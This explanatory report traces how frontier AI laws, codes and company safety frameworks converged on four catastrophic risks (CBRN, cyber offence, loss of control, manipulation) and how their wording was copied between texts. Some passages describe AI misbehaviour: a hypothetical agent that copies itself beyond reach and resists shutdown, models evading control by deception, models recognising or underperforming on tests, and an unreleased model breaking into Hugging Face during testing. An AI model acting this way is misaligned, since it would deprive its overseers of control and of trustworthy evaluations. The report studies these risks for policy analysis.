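# How frontier AI policy documents came to share a list of catastrophic risks

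## The four risks and the documents that list them

Frontier AI policy consists of the laws, codes, scientific assessments and company rules that deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, these documents have come to list much the same risks. The four that recur are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber capability, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. There is least agreement about manipulation, which is missing from several lists.

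This standard list is most explicit in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess these four risks, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a guide to the code.

### The four risks

CBRN risk is the risk that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or helps cause an accident with the materials. The EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has copied online, covers both. For example, a model might talk a person with no laboratory training through a failed step in growing a dangerous virus. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models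 would meaningfully help novices.

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to attack computer systems or help people do so. A model might find a flaw in a hospital's software, write code to exploit it and lock the patient records. Defenders want much of the same skill, since they have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

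Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. For example, an agent could copy itself to servers its developer cannot reach and keep running after the developer tries to turn it off. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly than the EU code does, also requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". They also describe a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control without any AI system resisting.

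Harmful manipulation is the use of AI to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. For example, a campaign might use a model to hold a tailored conversation with each of a million voters, none of whom know its purpose. It is hard to say where ordinary persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Bengio and colleagues say manipulation works without the target's full awareness or understanding, whereas persuasion includes rational argument. The EU code covers persuasion as well as deception, but only when it is used for "strategic distortion" and targets these groups.

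### Who writes the lists, and whom they bind

Most of the documents are policy instruments, meant to steer what AI developers do. The International AI Safety Report is an exception because it makes no policy recommendations and binds nobody. Governments started the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and a team of more than 30 people led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the report. Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts, as do companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the writers have full discretion over the text.

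A code of practice is closer to law. The EU's AI Act, a binding 2024 law, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how, so the code describes how they can do it. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its safety chapter over nine months, with several rounds of comment from companies and civil society, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

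How much legal protection companies get from signing the code is less clear than some summaries suggest. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the code complies with the Act. The code's own statement of objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, is weaker, stating that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The safer reading is that signatories get a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the EU's AI Office can still find that they fell short.

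Three American states have enacted frontier AI laws, as John Bailey notes in the American Enterprise Institute study *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California came first with SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains.

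Whether a rule applies to a developer also depends on how much computation was used to train its model. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk from 10^25, a tenth as many. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the EU threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

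China's main entry is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a government framework that is not legally binding. TC260, which writes technical standards, and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency centre, issued it in September 2025. Both bodies are under the country's internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Some evidence supports this. Within four months of the first version's release, TC260 drafted a map of the standards needed to carry it out, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 was already inviting organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

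Companies also write their own lists in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The evaluation group METR has released a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code. A framework starts as a promise that the company can rewrite. California has partly changed this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and make no materially false statements about their compliance, though they still choose much of what goes into it.

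Voluntary pledges are the least binding form. Companies promise a government that they will take certain precautions, but no court can enforce these promises. Seven companies made such commitments to the White House in July 2023, and others joined a wider pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A government can also ask for openness without a formal pledge. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes how officials encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit.

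| Date | Document | Issuer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven AI companies, with the White House | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | US president | Binding until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the AI Safety Summit | Political declaration, not binding |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | AI companies at the Seoul summit | Voluntary |
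| 2024 | AI Act | European Union | Binding; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260, China | Guidance, not binding |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first edition | Independent experts | None |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | Voluntary |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and CNCERT-CC, China | Guidance, not binding |
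| September 2025 | SB 53 | California | Binding |
| December 2025, amended March 2026 | RAISE Act | New York | Binding from January 2027 |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Independent experts | None |
| July 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Illinois | Binding from January 2027; many duties from 2028 |

### What a place on the list does

Before releasing a new model, a developer that has signed the EU code must consider a wide range of possible harms, from privacy to the environment, and decide for itself which of them the model poses on a systemic scale. But it must assess the four listed risks, which the code calls specified systemic risks, even if its engineers think the model is harmless. For each one, it must write scenarios of how the risk could come about, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

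The developer must also define measurable tiers of capability for each listed risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. For an unlisted risk, it may use another measure if tiers do not suit. It can go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must take steps such as delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add protections and repeat the assessment.

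The weak point is that developers, as CSET points out, decide how much risk is "acceptable". They must set the criteria in advance, which makes it harder to loosen them just before a launch. Listing a risk therefore ensures that someone looks for it, but leaves much open about how safe the model has to be.

California's SB 53 similarly ties most of its safety duties to a legal definition of "catastrophic risk", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A large developer must explain how it judges whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must publish summaries of its assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that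 it sets. A danger outside the definition triggers none of these assessments, however serious it is.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", a related but separately defined category, within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An earlier version of Illinois's law, the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

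### Capability, event and harm

These documents use "risk" to mean different things. A list can name a model's capability, such as finding flaws in software, or an event, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid. It can also set a harm threshold, such as a number of deaths, below which the rule does not apply.

A model can have the capability to help with a cyberattack for years without an attack happening, because an attack also needs an attacker and defenders may repair the flaw first. Even a successful attack can fall below a harm threshold, such as a theft of customer records that costs a company $10 million. Two documents can therefore both list "cyber" when one covers a skill that many models have and the other covers only a disaster.

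California's law combines kinds of model conduct, a single incident and a threshold of harm in one definition. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU code separates these elements more. It lists offensive cyber capabilities among the possible sources of risk and large-scale cyber-attacks among the risks themselves, with no casualty figure for either. Yet the tiers signatories use to judge those risks must refer to capabilities. Under both regimes, a developer therefore measures what its model can do, then has to infer what event could result and how much harm that event would cause.

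Each step from capability to attack to death toll adds guesswork. Testers can measure a capability before release, but this is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in testing. They also warn that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world risk. How likely an attack is depends on people outside the company, and the death toll depends on how well hospitals, utilities and governments respond.

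Loss of control fits this scheme least well. It is an event, but whether it happens depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. A model might be able to copy itself and never try, so a developer that tests only capabilities can't fully assess the risk. The EU Code of Practice therefore lists tendencies, such as resisting changes to the model's goals, separately from capabilities.

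### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act and the International AI Safety Report use "systemic risk" in different senses. In the Act, it means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on those models. In the report, Bengio and colleagues use it for harms that arise from wide use of AI across society, such as lost jobs or people becoming less able to make their own choices. They note the difference in a footnote and in the glossary.

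The same danger can fall into different categories under the two meanings of "systemic risk". A model that could help terrorists make a nerve agent poses a systemic risk under EU law, but the International AI Safety Report classes that danger as malicious use. Falling demand for young writers is among the report's systemic risks, but it is not one of the four risks that signatories of the EU code must always assess. Signatories would identify it, if at all, through "economic security", one of many examples they must consider when drawing up their own list.

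## The first lists of 2023 and the wording they passed on

Researchers assembled most of the standard list in the spring and summer of 2023, while working out what developers should test new models for. Within months, officials were writing similar lists into government texts.

### Two research lists

The first list came in May, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test for nine dangerous capabilities. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who now leads the International AI Safety Report.

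Five of the nine capabilities map fairly easily onto the standard list. Three of them match it almost by name: cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, and a combined entry for persuasion and manipulation. Deception and "self-proliferation" both relate to loss of control. A model that can self-proliferate can break out of the computer system it runs on, earn money, rent computing power and use it to run other AI systems.

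The other four were political strategy, long-horizon planning, AI development (building new AI systems or improving existing ones) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it). None of the government lists that followed includes any of these four except a small part of AI development.

Officials may have left out planning because customers pay for it and because it becomes dangerous mainly in combination with other skills. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities. The omission of situational awareness looks more serious, because that capability lets a model behave differently when it is being tested.

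Shevlane and colleagues reserved the word "extreme" for risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption such as a war between states. California's harm threshold is far lower.

They also left out two kinds of harm that they considered important. One was harm that depends mostly on how AI interacts with society, because testing a model reveals little about it. The other was harm from models that are bad at an important task, because existing tests suited it better. Some risks were therefore missing from the start because the new tests didn't suit them, not because anyone had shown them to be smaller.

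Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave a shorter list of four examples. Seven of the 24 authors had also worked on the May paper. They wrote that a frontier model might:

- let a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- produce and spread persuasive disinformation tailored to each person
- have unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities
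- evade human control through deception

This is nearly the standard list, but it omits radiological and nuclear weapons and has disinformation in place of harmful manipulation. The paper offered it as "just a few salient possibilities" and conceded that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulators to use. It also argued that a capability is dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model. If instructions for making a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little.

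### The White House commitments and the G7 code

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made in July 2023. In the first, the companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour. They would give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
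- cyber capabilities
- system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems
- models' capacity to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The July 2023 White House commitments don't mention nuclear weapons, although *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the testing commitment as covering nuclear threats. The testing commitment applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so at first it covered no model that the public could use.

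It is hard to tell how much the researchers influenced this list. The subjects overlap, and staff at three of the seven companies helped write the May paper. But the texts share little wording, and the White House list has no entry for persuasion or deception. The subjects may overlap only because the same small group of people was discussing the same dangers.

The next text is much more clearly linked to the White House list. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, published its voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. The code takes all five White House items, in the same order and often in the same words. It adds nuclear risks, interference with critical infrastructure, privacy and disinformation. It also adds a new item, the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction that harms a whole city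 or community.

Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments in July, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those commitments.

### Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley Declaration

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the day the G7 code came out. Unlike the commitments and the code, the order had legal force, so its drafters had to define the models it covered. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls them "dual-use foundation models". These models are broadly trained, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or could easily be modified to perform that well. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing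 the dangerous capability.

The order then gives three examples of such tasks, which match three of the four in Anderljung and colleagues' paper and come in the same order:

| Subject | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | White House, Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A "non-expert" can "design and synthesize" new biological or chemical weapons | "Non-experts" can more easily "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons |
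| Disinformation | Persuasive and individually tailored | No entry |
| Cyber | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| Control | Evading it "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evading it "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The phrase about deception and obfuscation is distinctive enough that coincidence is unlikely. The order's drafters may have taken it from the paper, or someone may have contributed to both, but the wording alone doesn't show which.

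A second list in the order is closer to the July commitments. Until official testing guidance existed, developers had to report the results of any tests on four subjects: easier access to biological weapons for "non-state actors", the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The reference to non-state actors also appears in the G7 code but not in the July text. Since the United States belongs to the G7, the drafters of the order and the code may well have seen each other's work.

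Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, these reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. California later adopted the 10^26 threshold in SB 53.

The Bletchley Declaration followed within days. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries as represented, including China, which is not a G7 member. Its text is much vaguer than the others. The governments said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI amplifying risks such as disinformation, but they didn't mention nuclear weapons or self-replication. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported complaints that the declaration needed to be more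 specific.

In a phrase that lasted, the Declaration attributes the risks of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". "Alignment" here means that a system does what people want.

### Three phrases, from Washington to Brussels

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act combines wording from these texts. A recital is a paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that explains the law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create duties by itself. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page credits its list of risks to unnamed "international approaches", which can be identified from its wording. The list begins with the Bletchley phrase, unchanged, and then covers all seven items of the G7 list in order.

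| Subject | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", then "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | "barriers to entry can be lowered, including for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |
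| Software flaws | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" |
| Self-replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Same as the G7 |

In the phrase about weapons, the White House list has a comma between "design" and "acquisition". The G7 version drops the comma, leaving "design acquisition", which makes no sense here. The EU recital has the same mistake, so its wording must have come from the G7 code or a draft of it, not from the American original.

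The recital also omits the G7's reference to non-state actors but keeps the words "including for" that introduced it. Weapons are therefore just one example of what AI could make easier, whereas both earlier texts are only about weapons.

All three documents refer to "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". The G7 text changed the White House's "aid" to "enable" and put "offensive" before "cyber capabilities". Both texts say that these capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and might belong in a product. The EU recital omits this and presents the capabilities only as a danger, although defenders also need them.

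The G7 drafters added "or training other models" to the self-replication entry, and the EU drafters copied the whole phrase. The addition is the closest any government text comes to the AI-development entry in Shevlane and colleagues' list. Read literally, it also covers ordinary work, since developers routinely use one model to help train another. Neither text explains when training other models becomes a risk.

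The G7 code's wording about models copying themselves was already three months old when the code came out, and seven AI companies had signed up to it. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* described the code's warnings on self-replication and CBRN weapons as a tacit endorsement of the controversial view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does.

None of these government lists uses the term "loss of control". The White House list includes self-replication, Executive Order 14110 includes models that evade oversight by deception, and the Bletchley Declaration includes alignment problems. Recital 110 combines self-replication and alignment but leaves out deception.

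Because of this copying, the agreement between the texts is weaker evidence than if the White House, the G7 and the EU had each studied the dangers independently and reached the same conclusion. Most of the recital's list comes from the G7's, and much of the G7's comes from the White House's. Still, the later drafters cut and added words, so they could have removed an item they thought was wrong.

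### Bias, discrimination and disinformation

Bias and disinformation moved on and off these lists separately:

| Text | Bias and discrimination | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Not among the nine capabilities | Covered by persuasion and manipulation |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Not among the four examples | One of the four examples |
| White House commitments | On the testing list | Not mentioned |
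| G7 code | On the testing list | On the testing list |
| Executive Order 14110 | In the general sections, but in neither list of dangerous capabilities | In the statement of purpose, but in neither list |
| Bletchley Declaration | Among the general issues that AI raises | A risk that frontier AI may amplify |
| Recital 110 | On the list | On the list |

The two research papers include persuasion or disinformation but leave out bias, for which, as Shevlane and colleagues noted, tests already existed. The list in the White House commitments includes bias but not disinformation, though the companies separately promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and video, which addresses part of the disinformation problem.

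Biden's order leaves bias off its list of dangerous capabilities but addresses it elsewhere. One of the order's eight guiding principles is about equity and civil rights, and its definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs. The order treats bias as a problem with AI in general, while its definition of dangerous models covers only weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control. The governments at Bletchley made a similar division, addressing bias in a paragraph on AI generally and frontier AI in a separate one. Later lists mostly kept this division, and bias is not among the EU code's four specified systemic risks.

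The meaning of disinformation also changed between documents. Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with a model's skill at changing what people believe and do, while the G7 code and recital 110 refer to "the facilitation of disinformation", which is about false content. A model that talks someone into a crime using only true statements has the skill that worried the researchers, but it hasn't spread disinformation. A model could also produce a crude fake photograph, which is disinformation, without being able to persuade anyone in conversation. OpenAI's approach was closer to the researchers' because it made persuasion one of the four risk categories it began tracking in December 2023.

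### What became of the American documents

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons given there concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation. AI appears only in the title of the revoked order.

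By then NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had copied the definition into a report on models whose weights anyone can download. The definition lost its legal basis when the binding American order ended. Recital 110, which contains phrases from a voluntary American pledge, remains part of an EU law.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on frontier models, in June 2026. Officials decide which models the order covers by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The analysis also describes a shift in focus from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks.

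The White House commitments survived the end of the order, as Wang and colleagues note, and nobody revoked them. By then 16 companies had signed. Eight joined in September 2023, when the White House also changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, even if a competitor already had a stronger one. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies had said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

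It became less clear what the commitments still meant in practice. FedScoop reported that before Trump returned to office, only a handful of companies would say publicly whether they were sticking to them. In early 2025 the commitments disappeared from Anthropic's website. According to People of Color in Tech (2025), Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Shevlane's co-authors, said that the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed them.

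Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance with the eight commitments using 30 yes-or-no criteria, including whether a company's red-teaming covered the listed risks. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company could score low because it did the work without publishing it. Apple had also signed less than six months before that cutoff.

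In September 2026 the heads of several American technology companies signed a new voluntary agreement at the White House. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report on 央广网, the website of China National Radio.

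## The risks that AI companies' own safety frameworks track

While governments were writing the first lists, AI companies began writing their own. Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on Anthropic's policy by the research centre GovAI.

### From a threat to a safeguard

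To make a danger one of its tracked categories, a company describes how a model could contribute to a disaster, decides how capable the model would have to be, works out how to test for that capability, and names the safeguards a model that capable would need.

The biological and chemical category in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how this works. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds in September 2026.

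1. The threat is that terrorists or other non-state actors use a model's help to make a known biological or chemical weapon, so that attacks become more likely and more frequent.
2. The threshold, which OpenAI calls "High", is a model that gives a novice meaningful help in making such a weapon. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the help must go beyond what that person could do with the tools available in 2021.
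3. The tests are quick evaluations that OpenAI can run on each new model, plus slower and deeper ones from time to time. OpenAI puts biology first and uses the biological results to judge the chemical danger too.
4. The safeguards are strict security controls and protections against misuse. The protections must be in place before the model's release.

The third step is the least certain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that a low score can help rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI therefore also consults experts and outside evaluators. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed the threshold only because it couldn't rule this out.

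A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known biological agents, or if it can run laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

OpenAI had to consider this rule for its cyber category in August 2026, when it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Separately, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. For two weeks, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also put its largest planned training run on hold but continued training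 on a smaller scale, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The rule refers to halting "further development", and OpenAI halted only part of its development. This complied with the rule only if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then, and OpenAI's own leaders judge whether it had.

### How OpenAI's list changed

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to rate models in each category before and after adding safeguards. These categories closely match those in the EU code, which came out 19 months later. The main difference is that OpenAI's framework lists model autonomy, which is a capability, while the EU code lists the event of losing control.

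The match didn't last. OpenAI cut its list in 2025, then published a second document in 2026 that restored all four:

| EU code, July 2025 | First framework, December 2023 | Second version, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | CBRN | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | CBRN |
| Offensive cyber capability | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cyber offence |
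| Loss of control | Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; other forms of autonomy under research | Loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion | Handled outside the framework | Harmful manipulation |

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must create a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not cause it, and either immediate or irreparable.

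These criteria exclude some dangers that people might consider just as serious. A harm that builds up slowly and could still be reversed doesn't qualify, however large. Neither does a danger that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI puts several such dangers in a separate group of "research categories", which includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to deliberately underperform on safety tests. OpenAI judged that the threat models for self-replication and long-running autonomous action were not yet mature enough.

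OpenAI also puts nuclear and radiological weapons in the research group. It says much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Building a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model can't supply.

OpenAI (2026) said it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The document serves as the company's published framework under California's law and as the public summary that the EU code requires. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own approach to the most serious risks.

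The new document borrows from both laws. It uses California's harm threshold but leaves out serious injuries. That threshold is far below the one in the Preparedness Framework. Its definition of loss of control combines the EU's phrase about being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model with California's list of crimes, which includes murder and extortion.

OpenAI has developed the four entries to different degrees. It has set three tiers of capability for cyber offence and three for CBRN, but the upper two CBRN tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and gives no tiers for manipulation. A regulator therefore can't infer from the term "CBRN" in the document that OpenAI has tested how much its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

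### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic has moved further from fixed thresholds. Its first policy set capability levels and the protections each would require. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, makes regular risk reports, with outside review, central. The notes on the old levels are now in an appendix.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers dangers including novel biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings. The first two have capability thresholds, and Anthropic had changed both since its previous report.

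For misalignment, Anthropic instead argues that the risk is low. It says that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if either judgement were wrong. This kind of argument suits loss of control better than a capability test alone, because that risk also depends on the model's tendencies. But outsiders can check a test score more easily than an argument with many steps, and Anthropic admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

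Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, compared how developers classified CBRN dangers in 2025. They found that nearly every developer put these dangers at its highest level of severity:

| Company | Framework | Classification of CBRN dangers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels | Levels 3 to 4 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | High to critical risk |
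| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical capability level |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Critical risk threshold |
| Microsoft | Frontier governance framework | High to critical risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Catastrophic malicious use |

The comparison makes the companies look more alike than they are. For example, it lists OpenAI under "CBRN", although OpenAI's thresholds cover only biological and chemical weapons. Two companies can also both use the word "critical" while setting different thresholds for it. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, themselves complain that the frameworks lack specific, verifiable measures of a model's tendency to cause CBRN harm.

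Some of the agreement comes from companies reading each other's documents. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The Frontier Governance Framework also draws on a proposal by the evaluation group METR. As with the government texts, this borrowing makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

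### The Seoul commitments and a study of 12 frameworks

Most companies wrote their frameworks after the Seoul summit of May 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to explain at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. The commitments did not specify which risks to cover, so each company could choose its own.

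The Seoul commitments required little change to the list of risks at a company that already had a framework. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress just before the Paris summit, it pointed to the Preparedness Framework it had published five months before Seoul. Companies writing their first framework could model it on the existing ones.

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

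Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so methods already exist to close many of the gaps.

The median score for identifying risks was 16%. This score combines how well a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm, so it doesn't measure the share of important dangers that a framework covers. Companies did worst at looking for unknown risks, where most scored close to zero. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and have no process for noticing new threats.

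Companies listed loss of control as a risk, but they mostly described research they hoped to do on it instead of protections they would put in place. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often using words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

This vagueness now has legal consequences. A company in California can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Violations are also harder to catch when a company promises less or words its promises less precisely.

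The scores measure what the companies' documents contain rather than how safe the companies are. The researchers recorded whether a commitment was present without rating its quality, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes. Scoring also required their own judgement, and the standard they used came from an earlier paper led by one of the study's co-authors, Siméon Campos. A company that manages risk well in a way that differs from this standard could score badly. The study also predates Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 documents.

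### Did lawmakers copy the companies?

There is a good case that lawmakers simply adopted the risks companies were already testing for. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI had nearly the same four categories as the EU code well before anyone drafted the code. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some voluntary practices into legal requirements. If the list spread this way, companies had a large say in which dangers of their own products the law would cover.

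The timing makes it more plausible that company frameworks influenced the EU code than that they influenced the Act. The Act's list of risks repeats the wording of the G7 code, which came out only six weeks after Anthropic's first policy and before OpenAI's. The two research lists of 2023 also predate every company framework, though some of their authors worked for AI companies.

The EU code made manipulation one of its four risks in July 2025, three months after OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework, so the code's drafters did not just copy the latest company list. OpenAI then brought the risk back in its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the code, so in that case the law changed a company's list. The companies' influence is clearer in the lawmakers' method, in which a developer publishes a framework and follows it, than in the choice of risks.

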